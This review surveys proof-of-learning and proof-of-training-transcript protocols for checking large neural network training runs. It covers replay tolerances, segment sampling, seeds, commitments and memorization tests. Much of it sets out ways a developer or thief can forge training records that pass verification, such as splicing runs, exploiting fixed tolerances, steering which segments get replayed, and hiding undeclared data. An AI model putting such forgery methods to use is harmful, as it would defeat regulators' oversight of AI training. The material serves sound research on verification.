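# Making proof-of-learning protocols hard to spoof when verifying large neural network training runs

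## The original protocol and the harder problem Shavit posed

A proof-of-learning protocol lets the developer of a neural network show how it trained the network. The developer hands over a record of the training run, and a second party checks it by repeating parts of the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the idea to settle disputes over who owns a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022), wanted governments to use it to check that companies and other governments keep to agreed rules on training large models. This use is more demanding because a false record has to fail the check even when a rich and determined developer has prepared it. Shavit left finding a protocol with that property as an open problem.

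In this literature, the Prover is the party that trained the model, and the Verifier is the party that checks the Prover's record of the training. The Verifier may be a court, a regulator or a foreign government. A spoof is a false record meant to pass the check.

### What a training run leaves behind

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The weights start at random values. At each step the software feeds the network a batch of data, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. A large run repeats this many thousands of times. Developers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer state (running averages that the update rule uses), mainly so that they can resume after a crash. A segment is the part of the run between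 two neighbouring checkpoints. The training transcript consists of the checkpoints, the data in the order the network received them, the settings, and the random seeds (short numbers from which the software derives its random choices).

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published an unusually complete record of a training run. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights for 80,957 steps on 48 Nvidia H100 processors, which took about four weeks. They released the whole dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and the single seed that fixes the order of the data. Each checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight plus eight for the optimizer's two running averages, and the full set takes about 13 terabytes. This model is small, and Shavit notes that a single checkpoint of the largest models may take terabytes.

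The obvious way to check a training transcript is to repeat the whole run, but that costs too much to do routinely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 cost about $500 million. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

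The second run would not end at the same weights either. Computers round nearly every arithmetic result, so the order of additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back down each time, while adding the two fours first gives 1,010. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in an order that depends on the hardware. The specialised matrix units on Nvidia's chips also accumulate sums in their own internal formats, which *Hawkeye* (2026) lists as a separate source of mismatch. Training then magnifies the differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

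Jia and colleagues measured this drift on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They repeated a full run with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. The two final models were 0.955 times as far apart as two unrelated models. When they replayed one step at a time, starting each step from the recorded weights, the figure was 0.001. The deterministic mode in PyTorch, the software they used, lowered the full-run figure to 0.569 for this network but gave no such reduction for the larger ResNet-50. Proof-of-learning is therefore designed around having the Verifier replay short segments, each from its own recorded starting point, so that the noise has no time to build up.

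Donaghy and colleagues achieved exact replay across different machines by fixing the order of every sum in the run, but this cost about five times as much as optimized training. That is a large expense for a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and for ordinary runs the Verifier has to accept a near match.

### The protocol of Jia and colleagues

The adversary in the 2021 paper is a thief who copies a finished model and claims to have trained it, so a court has to decide between two claimants. Jia and colleagues assume that the thief has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and even the full training set. The thief lacks the randomness of the original run (the starting weights, the order of the batches, the hardware noise) and therefore the path that led to the final weights. They also intended the protocol for a model's owner who hires workers to do the training and wants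 to know that they did it properly.

A spoof counts as "dishonest" only if it takes less computation than the original training did. The protocol isn't designed to stop a thief who uses a full run's worth of computation to produce a fake transcript, since that thief gains nothing from the theft.

While training, the Prover logs the weights at every k-th step, the list of data points in each batch, a hash of those data points, and the settings in force. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. Publishing a hash therefore ties the Prover to a file without revealing it, which cryptographers call a commitment. This lets the Prover keep a dataset private until the Verifier asks for it, and stops the Prover from inventing data afterwards to fit the logged weights. The Prover then encrypts the record so that only the Verifier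 can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp, which prevents a thief from copying the record or claiming to have been first.

The Verifier first checks the starting weights. If the Prover says they were random, the Verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer to check whether its weights plausibly came from the stated distribution. ResNet-20 failed this test after seven training steps on average, and ResNet-50 after one, so a thief cannot simply present stolen weights as a random start. If the run began from an existing model, the Prover must also supply a proof for that model.

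Next the Verifier computes how far the weights moved in each segment and, for every epoch (one pass through the dataset), replays the Q segments where they moved farthest. For each, it loads the checkpoint at the start, applies the k logged updates, and compares its result W′ with the reported checkpoint W. The segment passes if d(W, W′) ≤ δ, where d is a distance between weight vectors and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two unrelated models. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a plain-language account of the work, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) set it two orders of magnitude below the distance between unrelated models.

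The verifier picks the largest updates to catch a particular spoof that takes little compute. The thief fine-tunes the stolen model a little, trains a fresh model from a random start for a few steps, and splices the two logs together. Every segment is then genuine except the one where the weights jump from the fresh model to the stolen one. In the experiments, that jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models and far larger than any real update, so replaying only the largest update in each epoch exposed it. Jia and colleagues recognized that a thief who knows Q can get around this by raising the learning rate to create Q very large but legitimate updates in every epoch, which pushes the splice out of the top Q. To counter this, they suggested a larger Q, some random replays and periodic checks of the model's accuracy.

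A thief could try to work backwards from the final weights to a plausible starting point. Jia et al. conjectured, but did not prove, that this would take at least as much computation as training, because each backward step requires at least one gradient computation. By 2022, other researchers had broken the protocol.

### The arithmetic of random replay

If the Verifier chose segments at random, a cheater could not predict which ones it would replay. Suppose that a share q of the segments is false and that a replay always exposes a false segment. Each random draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − q, so replaying n segments detects the cheating with probability of about 1 − (1 − q)^n.

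With q = 1% and n = 300, this comes to about 95%, regardless of the run's length. In a run of 100,000 segments, replaying 300 takes the Verifier only 0.3% of the original computation.

Sampling saves little work when very few segments are false. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, the same 300 replays find it about 3% of the time, and the Verifier would have to replay 9,500 segments to reach 95%. In the ResNet experiments, which had 390 steps per epoch, replaying one random step per epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the splice.

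A single false segment can be a splice, in which case everything before it can describe an innocent run unconnected with the final model, while the real training happened off the record. Smaller falsifications can matter too. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Random replay works well against a Prover who cheats throughout the run, but a competent Prover doesn't need to do that. Later designs have tried to direct replay at suspicious segments. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add a fingerprint of the weights at every update, which takes little compute and is meant to expose tampering that touches only a few weights. They still pick the steps to replay at random, so the chance of catching a cheat still depends on how many steps are false.

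### Shavit's scheme

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a cluster holds a slice of the weights, called a shard. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware briefly halts the computation at random moments, copies the shard and stores a hash of it. The moments must be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. Inspectors later examine a random sample of the Prover's chips. For each weight snapshot, the Prover must give them a training transcript that leads to it.

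At this stage the Verifier can check a small sample of chips, because a large run necessarily leaves traces on many of them. Shavit estimates that if an owner of 100,000 chips carried out a run of about 10^25 operations, inspectors who checked about 770 chips a year would have a 90% chance of discovering it.

Developers would not willingly give their data and weights to a regulator, let alone to a rival state. Shavit therefore has the Prover report only hashes at first. The files go into a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, replays the chosen segments, compares the outcome with the snapshot and reports only whether the Prover passed.

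The whole arrangement hangs on whether the transcript is the real one. Shavit calls this problem proof-of-training-transcript (PoTT), and defines it for a pair of procedures. R lays down how the Prover must train and what it must report, and V is the check that the Verifier runs. A transcript consists of the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints. V must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁. A spoof is a transcript whose data differ from the true data by at least δ₃ insertions and deletions, or whose settings differ by at least δ₄ on some agreed measure. Two properties then describe how good the pair is:

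- It is "J-efficient" if V finishes within time J.
- It is "F-hard" if no algorithm that receives the true transcript and runs for less than time F can produce a spoof that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

The Verifier wants J to be small and F to be enormous.

PoTT is harder than proof-of-learning for two reasons, and both undercut the case that Jia and colleagues made for their protocol. First, the Prover carried out the training run, so it knows the true transcript, including the secret randomness that stopped the thief. It can start from a genuine record and alter only the incriminating parts. Second, Shavit allows for a Prover that will spend more on the spoof than the original training cost, such as a state willing to pay double to train a forbidden model unnoticed. An argument that spoofing costs as much as training gives no protection against such a Prover.

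Even with a large budget, the Prover cannot produce a spoof just by training a second, innocent model, because that model's weights would not match the snapshot. It needs another path to the same weights, or a convincing fake of one. Shavit gives a crude example in which the Prover claims that the snapshot shows the random starting weights from before training began.

### What the Verifier has on its side

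Shavit nevertheless identifies several sources of leverage for the Verifier. He treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rules only if it expects to keep appearing compliant. Such a Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the Verifier will apply, so the Verifier can build up secret tests, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its detection methods. Secret tests may well deter cheating, but they are a weak basis for a guarantee because outsiders can't judge how good they are, and a Prover that must trust the cluster with its weights will probably want to know what code runs there.

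Seeded initial weights are harder to fake than weights checked only by a statistical test like the one from 2021, because a great many hand-picked weight vectors look random enough to pass such a test. If R requires the Prover to generate every run's starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known generator, the Verifier can regenerate them and compare. The Prover then cannot pass off trained weights as random ones, or stay under a limit on training compute by reporting one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last one stopped.

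Shavit's most promising suggestion is for the Prover to commit to its settings and data batches before training by hashing them. The chip's firmware logs the hash to prove that it predates any snapshot of the weights. When the Prover commits, nobody knows what weights a snapshot will capture, so the Prover cannot tailor a false dataset to produce them. The Prover could still commit to one dataset and train on another, and detecting that would require replay or some other test.

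Commitment also requires the data to exist before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its data during training by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Shavit wrote that it was not obvious how to extend the approach to that case. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol for the same reason.

The Verifier sees only a shard, or slice, of the weights, so a Prover might look for a spoof that matches just that shard. Shavit thought this would be about as hard as spoofing the full model, because the invented weights outside the shard would also need a believable training history, but he presented this as an intuition. Overall, he judged that there might be "a long way to go". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) was somewhat more hopeful. It restated the task as proving that a transcript is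 the only feasible one leading to the observed shards, rated the task's feasibility as medium and gave a timescale of one to three years.

### A second definition, and a gap in the first

In the same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied a narrower version of the problem, proof-of-training-data (PoTD), which concerns only the data used to produce a given set of weights, not the training settings. They split the task into two conditions. Uniqueness means that the Prover cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training. Faithfulness means that the Verifier detects checkpoints that training on the claimed data could not have produced.

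Replay tests only faithfulness, not uniqueness. If the Prover has found a second genuine path to the same weights, every segment of it will pass, and so would a complete re-run. Uniqueness has to come from restrictions on how the Prover may train, such as seeds and commitments. Choi and colleagues built tools for both faithfulness and uniqueness, and described these tools as heuristics without a proof of security.

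The two definitions also differ in what they demand of the Verifier. If δ₂ is 5%, Shavit's F-hardness rules out spoofs within the compute budget that pass more than 95% of the time, but allows one that passes 90% of the time. Choi and colleagues require the Verifier to reject every computationally feasible spoof with probability at least 1 − δ₂, so each has at most a 5% chance of passing. Shavit almost certainly meant something like this, because he subtracts δ₂ when he calculates the Verifier's final confidence, which makes sense only if δ₂ limits the chance that a spoof passes. His literal definition might be enough against an extremely cautious covert adversary, who would not cheat even with a 90% chance of success, but it would give a treaty partner little assurance against a bolder one.

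On another point, the later definition is too strict. It counts any dataset other than the true one as a spoof, even if the two differ in a single example, and Choi and colleagues concede that an efficient Verifier will almost certainly miss a change of a few data points. Under Shavit's thresholds δ₃ and δ₄, such small differences do not count as spoofs. A workable standard would combine his thresholds with Choi and colleagues' probability of rejection, and whoever sets δ₃ would have to decide how much undeclared data to allow a Prover.

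## Attack experiments on the original protocol and the assumptions they tested

Two teams soon showed how to fool the 2021 protocol. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced spoofs that passed the check and cost less than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found much cheaper ones. Fang's team included all seven designers of the original protocol, and it traced the trouble to three assumptions that the protocol needs:

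- **Reproducibility:** replaying an honest step gives almost the recorded weights, with an error that never exceeds a known bound.
- **Representativeness:** the Verifier can replay some of the segments and conclude from them that the rest are sound.
- **Cheapness:** nobody who holds only the final weights and the data can produce a valid record for less, on average, than honest training costs.

A record with false segments can pass verification if the reproducibility or representativeness assumption fails. If the cheapness assumption fails, every segment of the spoof is genuine, so even replaying the whole record would not expose it.

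Both teams kept the set-up of the 2021 paper. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes) for 200 epochs, and generally repeated each experiment five times. Zhang and colleagues added a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of ImageNet, which has larger photographs. They compared the computation a spoof needed with that of an honest CIFAR run, which takes 200 × 390 = 78,000 gradient computations. They counted a spoof as successful if it had smaller replay errors than an honest record and took less time and storage to produce.

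### Reproducibility: how much error to forgive

Zhang and colleagues' first attempt failed. Its replay error on CIFAR-10 was still about eight times that of an honest record after as much computing time as honest training takes. Their later attacks succeeded on all three datasets. These attacks broke the reproducibility assumption by exploiting the slack in a tolerance that stays the same throughout the run.

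Success depended on the length of the false record. On CIFAR-10, the record needed more than 1,000 steps to pass on every distance measure tested, and fewer than 4,000 to take less time to produce than an honest run. On CIFAR-100, the attack worked only between 1,300 and 1,700 steps, but a faster variant of the attack worked between 1,500 and 4,000. The spoof still took less time than honest training when the thief had the slowest of four graphics processors and the honest trainer had the fastest.

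The attack did not at first convince the protocol's designers. In a May 2022 blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues objected that Zhang and colleagues had placed the checkpoints 100 steps apart, because such long segments need a wide tolerance, which helps the thief. They argued that the Verifier should set the interval, and with checkpoints ten steps apart the attack failed on CIFAR-100. They also noticed that the replay errors in the attack paper were about ten times smaller than their own. They suspected that Zhang and colleagues had created and checked the records on the same machine, which a real thief could not count on, but they had no code to test this.

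The complaint about the interval is only partly fair. Zhang and colleagues say that the 2021 paper suggested one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, and that they shortened the interval to 100 steps so that the Verifier could replay up to three segments per epoch. Short intervals also use a lot of storage. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the 13-terabyte record of OPEN-1B would grow to about 130 terabytes.

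The two groups also disagree about how much computation a spoof takes. Zhang and colleagues estimated 31 gradient computations for each false step, so a spoof of up to about 2,500 steps would take less computation than an honest run. Fang and colleagues later timed the released code and got a figure between four and five times as high. That would lower the limit to about 540 steps, too few for the CIFAR-10 spoof to pass on every distance measure.

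This disagreement soon lost its importance, because Fang and colleagues found their own attack. It broke the same assumption at the protocol's original settings, and it passed even when the Verifier replayed every segment. For each segment, it needed less computation than running one batch through the network once, and it needed no training data. The group had written in the blog post that keeping the data from the thief would easily deal with the problem, but their attack showed that it would not.

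The underlying difficulty is choosing the tolerance. Suppose the Verifier wants to accept 99% of honest steps. Fang and colleagues proved that each step has a smallest tolerance that achieves this, as long as the noise follows a continuous probability distribution. As the tolerance grows from zero, the share of honest results within it rises without jumps from 0% towards 100%, so it must reach 99% somewhere. Similarly, if the distribution of false steps were known, there would be a largest tolerance that accepted no more than, say, 1% of them. If this maximum is below the minimum that honest steps require, no tolerance can meet both targets.

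These proofs show that a best tolerance exists, but not how to calculate it. To calculate it, the Verifier would need to know the distribution of the noise at each step, which depends on the Prover's chips and software and on the state of the network. Fang and colleagues left open how to construct the best tolerance and whether a thief could still get past it.

A tolerance proportional to the length of the training step works better than a fixed one. For example, an honest replay might have an error of 0.1 on a step of length 10 and 0.005 on a step of length 0.5, which is 1% of the step in both cases. A fixed tolerance of 0.2 is 2% of the long step, which leaves little room for cheating, but 40% of the short one. When steps are shorter than 0.1, the replay can move in the opposite direction and still land within the tolerance.

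Fang and colleagues therefore let the tolerance scale with the step. A segment passes if the gap between the reported update g and the replayed update g′ is smaller than α times the length of the shorter one:

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This rule limits the difference in direction as well as in length. With α = 1, the two updates must point within 60 degrees of each other. That setting rejected all the attacks known at the time, including Fang and colleagues' own. It did not seem to penalize honest Provers who take short steps, since a network trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller passed in all five runs. However, Fang and colleagues could not prove that the rule was optimal.

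Setting α = 1 is generous, since the error may be almost as long as the update itself. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) used a similar relative measure on networks of up to 500,000 weights and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the Verifier's own honest replays. For an image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the calibration run. With a tolerance of 0.65, one segment passed although the cheater had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

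Later researchers have mostly measured the noise, because deriving it for a whole network is hard. *TAO* (2025) calculates bounds on the rounding error of each operation in a network, but treats carrying them through a deep network as impractical and adds measured thresholds. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared honest replays on ten types of graphics processor for several models, including Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. With the training configuration held fixed, the measured limits wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. In the same study, a manipulated run passed the original protocol's weight comparison even with a checkpoint at every step, so shorter intervals alone do not make that comparison secure. A Verifier in 2026 can therefore measure a workable tolerance, but cannot show that it is the tightest one.

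### Representativeness: which segments to replay

Fang and colleagues also carried out the attack that Jia and colleagues had foreseen, in which a thief who knows the number of replays steers the Verifier towards genuine segments. The attack broke the representativeness assumption. With five replays per epoch, the false segments always escaped detection, though more replays would have caught them.

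Fang and colleagues define a set of segments as representative if it contains at least one false segment whenever the record contains any. They assume that a small representative set exists. Read literally, this assumption is true of every record. If segment 4,000 is false, for example, it is a representative set by itself. The problem is to find such a set without replaying every segment.

To learn about segments it doesn't check, the Verifier would need to check segments whose soundness depends on theirs. Replay doesn't provide this dependence because it starts from the recorded weights, wherever they came from, so a segment can pass even if the one before it is false. The size of an update doesn't help either, because it describes only one segment. Fang and colleagues argue that a good selection rule would have to consider how updates relate to one another, for instance by picking out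 updates that could not have occurred if earlier ones had been wrong. They point out that optimization researchers have long worked on similar questions without settling them. Choosing segments at random prevents the Prover from controlling which ones are checked, but a few false segments would still probably go undetected.

### Cheapness: whether a genuine shortcut exists

The assumption about how much compute spoofing takes held up in the experiments, though nobody has proved it. Fang and colleagues first tested whether a thief could reach the stolen weights just by training in the same way. They trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. The finished ResNet-20 models were about 71 apart on average, while each model's weights had a norm (length) of about 55. Two vectors of that length at right angles would be about 78 apart, so the models were nearly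 unrelated. ResNet-50 results were similar, with a distance of about 58 and a norm of about 45. A thief therefore has to use the stolen weights to guide the training.

They then tried to guide training toward the stolen weights by reordering the data. Starting from a network unrelated to the stolen one, they took one training step on each image in turn and measured whether the step reduced the distance to the stolen weights. No step did, either at the start or after 200 epochs of preliminary training. They inferred that reordering the data was unlikely to work, because the update for a batch is the average of the updates for its images.

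This inference isn't conclusive, because each update may contain a small movement towards the target and a larger one sideways, and averaging updates can cancel the sideways part. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues let the thief tamper with the optimizer's update rule, which the protocol does not allow. Combinations of updates then brought the network steadily closer to the target, but it was still far away after 200 epochs, the length of an honest run.

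Fang and colleagues' attack with synthetic data also failed. They generated training data meant to pull the network towards the stolen weights while it also learned its task, but when it did better at one, it often did worse at the other. They gave a related explanation for the failure of Zhang and colleagues' first attack. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers and an update of ResNet-20 of about 270,000, so altering an image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. This argument is persuasive for one image, but a batch of 128 images contains about 393,000 numbers, more than the network has weights. Counting numbers therefore does not rule out the attack for ResNet-20, although restricting pixels to whole values still makes it harder.

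Fang and colleagues derived a lower bound on the compute needed by a thief who repeats honest training until a run happens to use unusually little. Suppose the compute used by honest runs has a standard deviation of 5% of the average, and the thief wants a record from a run that used half the average. The thief would need at least about 110 full runs for a two-in-three chance, even if every run ended at the stolen weights. Fang and colleagues also showed that, when honest runs vary little in compute, a method that uses little compute would mostly produce records of a kind that honest training rarely produces, which a Verifier might learn to recognize. Neither result rules out a clever method of producing valid records with little compute. It is an open problem in learning theory whether knowing one good solution for a deep network reduces the compute needed to find a valid training path to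 it, and they concluded that no one could prove the protocol secure without solving this problem.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, built a formal model of forged records, but they assumed the hard part rather than proving it. They assume that a thief cannot reach the stolen weights with less computation than the owner used, unless the thief builds those weights into the training algorithm. They also assume that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than computing an update. They support the second assumption by arguing that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, which is plausible but not a proof.

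### From small classifiers to large runs

Even a small language model such as OPEN-1B has about 6,000 times as many weights as ResNet-20. The successful attacks would probably still work on large runs, including those of large language models, if the Verifier applied the same rules. They exploited a fixed tolerance and a predictable choice of segments, and neither weakness depends on the size of the network or the type of data.

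The failed attacks are much weaker evidence about large models. A few search methods did not reach the target in one family of image classifiers, and a network with billions of weights could be easier or harder to steer toward one. The measured noise doesn't transfer either, because large runs use thousands of chips and often lower numerical precision. The rule of replaying a few segments per epoch is also meaningless for a language model that trains on most of its text only once.

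These experiments also leave out the Prover that worries Shavit, who already has a genuine training path to the weights. A distance of 71 is an obstacle only for an attacker who stole the weights and has no such path.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, studied a Prover of this kind. It holds the full record, with a checkpoint for every step, and wants to deny having used certain examples. To do so, the Prover keeps the checkpoints but reports different data, chosen to produce nearly the same updates. Suliman and colleagues tested existing methods for this on networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights and compared the resulting errors with the noise of honest replays.

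When the Prover had to replace a whole batch at standard 32-bit precision, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise from honest replays. With bfloat16, a two-byte number format common in large runs, honest replays are much noisier, and the error was only about 100 times the largest noise. When the Prover replaced one example in a batch of 100 in this format, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise and sometimes about ten times as large. Large substitutions therefore look detectable with the methods known so far, but noise may mask small ones unless the replay is exact.

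The Verifier can detect even the large substitutions only if it sets the tolerance well, and the noise depends on the hardware. Suliman and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that measures errors of about 10⁻⁸ on its own chip and adopts that as its limit. An honest record from another type of chip could show errors of 10⁻⁶, and the Verifier would reject it. Suliman and colleagues found no link between network size and noise, but their largest network had fewer than six million weights.

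In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) analyzed the same kind of substitution mathematically, asking what share of the space of possible data points would produce a given update to within an error ε. For linear regression and one-layer networks, they proved that this share shrinks at least in proportion to ε. For more general models, under certain regularity assumptions, it shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 10, the scaling factor is 10⁻¹⁰. They concluded that suitable substitutes are so unusual that a statistical test of the reported data could expose them.

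This is encouraging, but it only addresses how rare the substitutes are. A Prover would search for them systematically instead of drawing data at random, and could find them easily even if they are rare. For example, the solutions of a system of linear equations fill a vanishingly small share of the space around them, yet a computer finds them easily.

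## Experiments on later defences

In most tests of the early attacks, the attacker was a thief who had only the final weights and the data. Choi and colleagues instead defended against a developer who has the true transcript and wants to hide some of the training data. They kept replay and added one tool that fixes the run's random choices and another that checks each checkpoint for signs of recent training on the data claimed for it.

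### Tying the random choices to the data

The Prover hashes every example in the dataset, appends a 32-bit number it chooses, and hashes the whole list to get the seed for the run. Public generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, and the Verifier can recompute both from the hashes alone. Because the Prover can choose the number, an honest developer can run several experiments on the same data.

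Changing one bit of one example produces a different seed, which gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated training order. The Prover therefore can't choose a convenient starting point. It also can't craft examples that push the network in a chosen direction, because it would need to know the weights when the network sees each example, and those weights depend on the finished dataset. An example that pushed the same way regardless of the weights would get around this, but Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make one. Their argument also treats the hash function as perfectly random, which is an idealization.

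The seed doesn't stop a Prover that plans its lie before training. It can compute the seed from an innocent dataset, then train on that dataset in the required order while mixing in undeclared data. Choi and colleagues call this data addition, and their tools are least effective against it.

### Signs of recent training

Language models predict text they have just been trained on slightly better than comparable text they have never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, which is the model's prediction error. The memorization of an example d at a checkpoint W is

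M(d, W) = average loss on validation examples − loss on d

The validation examples are the last items in the seeded order, so the Prover can't hand-pick them, and it leaves them out of training. The memorization delta is the change in M from one checkpoint to the next, M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁). It should be large if the Prover trained on d in segment i.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then slowly faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of public models with a published data order, where it was clearer in the model with one billion weights than in the one with 70 million. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning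 rate is low.

The memorization pattern exposes several kinds of invented checkpoint. A Prover that splices two runs together can hide the jump in the weights by inserting blends of the checkpoints on either side. In the GPT-2 experiment, well-chosen blends kept the validation loss normal but lacked the memorization peaks, and 1% of the data was enough to show that the peaks were missing. Without blends, memorization of all the data from before the splice stopped abruptly.

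A related test estimates how much of the claimed data the Prover skipped. The Verifier finds the jump threshold that, say, only 10% of validation examples fall below. If the Prover skipped half of a segment's data, the skipped examples behave like validation examples, so at least 5% of the segment should fall below the same threshold. Dividing the segment's percentage by the validation percentage gives an upper estimate of the share skipped. Over 20 random seeds, this estimate consistently separated honest segments from ones where the Prover had skipped as little as 5% of the data. A high ratio doesn't prove skipping, so the Verifier would use it to pick segments for replay.

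Memorization tests can't reveal undeclared data, because the Verifier doesn't know which examples to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one segment, the memorization plot did not change. However, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and replaying it exposed the addition. A Prover might suppress this movement by secretly lowering the learning rate. Choi and colleagues also concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected.

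The new tests use 1.3% as much compute as training when they sample 1% of the data, not counting any replay. Choi and colleagues do not prove that their methods are secure, and they present them as an opening proposal for others to attack.

Two later teams tested the memorization check. Su and colleagues adapted it to segments of ten steps while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B. A Prover that nudged the updates towards chosen wrong answers succeeded for 86 of 100 targets, the same number as without the check. Liu and Sharma found that the check could not reliably detect added data. These results confirm the weakness that Choi and colleagues had admitted, though Su and colleagues ran the check without the replay meant to accompany it.

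### Data rebuilt from the trajectory

Chang and colleagues also looked for a link between data and checkpoints, but their adversary has stolen the model and, unlike the thief in the 2021 paper, also knows the random seed. It can submit its training algorithm as a finished program, and the Verifier may not notice that the program includes an extra term that pulls the weights towards the stolen model.

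Chang and colleagues base their argument on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In honest training, the data determine the trajectory of the weights. In the thief's program, the pull towards the stolen model is the same whatever the data are, so the trajectory depends less on the data. They conclude that the mutual information between data and trajectory is higher for the honest record. If the thief invents the trajectory first, by blending random weights with the stolen ones, any data that would produce it should look unlike real data.

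Mutual information is too hard to estimate for millions of weights, so the test uses a substitute. The Verifier takes a stretch of the submitted trajectory and, without needing the private training data, constructs synthetic data that would move the network from the start of that stretch to its end. It then trains new models on the synthetic data and measures their accuracy on real test examples. The claimant whose trajectory yields the most accurate models wins.

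Chang and colleagues report that the test identified the owner under every attack they simulated, including those that had broken earlier schemes, and that it worked better with larger models and more complex data. However, the theorem establishes only the direction of the difference, and the accuracy test measures that difference indirectly. The scheme also fits Shavit's setting poorly, because a regulator has only one record and no rival record to compare it with. A developer that trained on undeclared data would also have a genuine trajectory, which should yield useful synthetic data.

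### Statistics that a cheater can copy

Nguyen and colleagues directly compared statistical checks with replay. Their system, SciCheck, is for scientists who want to check whether a colleague trained a model as stated. The colleague first posts a full description of the planned run. A verifier then trains a reference model from the same description and compares statistics of its gradients (the directions in which each step moves the weights) with those the colleague reports. The verifier also replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

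The most useful statistic is the "effective signal", the squared average of the gradient's entries divided by their average square. Reversing the sign of a random share s of the entries shrinks the average without changing the entries' sizes, so the signal falls to (1 − 2s)² of its original value. The check caught every run with s = 30%, where 16% of the signal remains, but on two of the three types of network it caught no runs with s = 10%, where 64% remains.

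Statistical checks could barely detect a scientist who stopped training early and filled in the record with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. The best detector ranked such a run as more suspicious than an honest one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Replay exposed the forgery whenever it covered a segment that was entirely false. When 10% of the run was false, between 31% and 47% of forgeries still passed the full set of checks, close to the 35% expected from replaying ten randomly chosen segments (0.9¹⁰). When half was false, none passed. Replaying 29 segments would catch at least 95% of runs that were 10% false.

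Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as repeating the training, mostly because of the reference run, so the design is impractical for a large model. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgeries designed to survive replay. As described, the protocol also doesn't check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, or that the last one ends at the submitted model, although comparing hashes would fix that.

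Choi and colleagues' memorization test is harder to spoof with copied numbers because the Verifier computes it from the checkpoints. But replay provided the most dependable evidence in both studies, so the quality of replay is important.

### Exact replay

A Verifier that could reproduce each segment bit for bit would need no tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this across three types of Nvidia processor. The Prover computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits, which normally removes the differences between chips. Occasionally two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, just as 2.4999 and 2.5001 would round to 2 and 3 as whole numbers. The Prover therefore logs which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the Verifier rounds them the same way.

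Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. The final weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three chips. In an unoptimized prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

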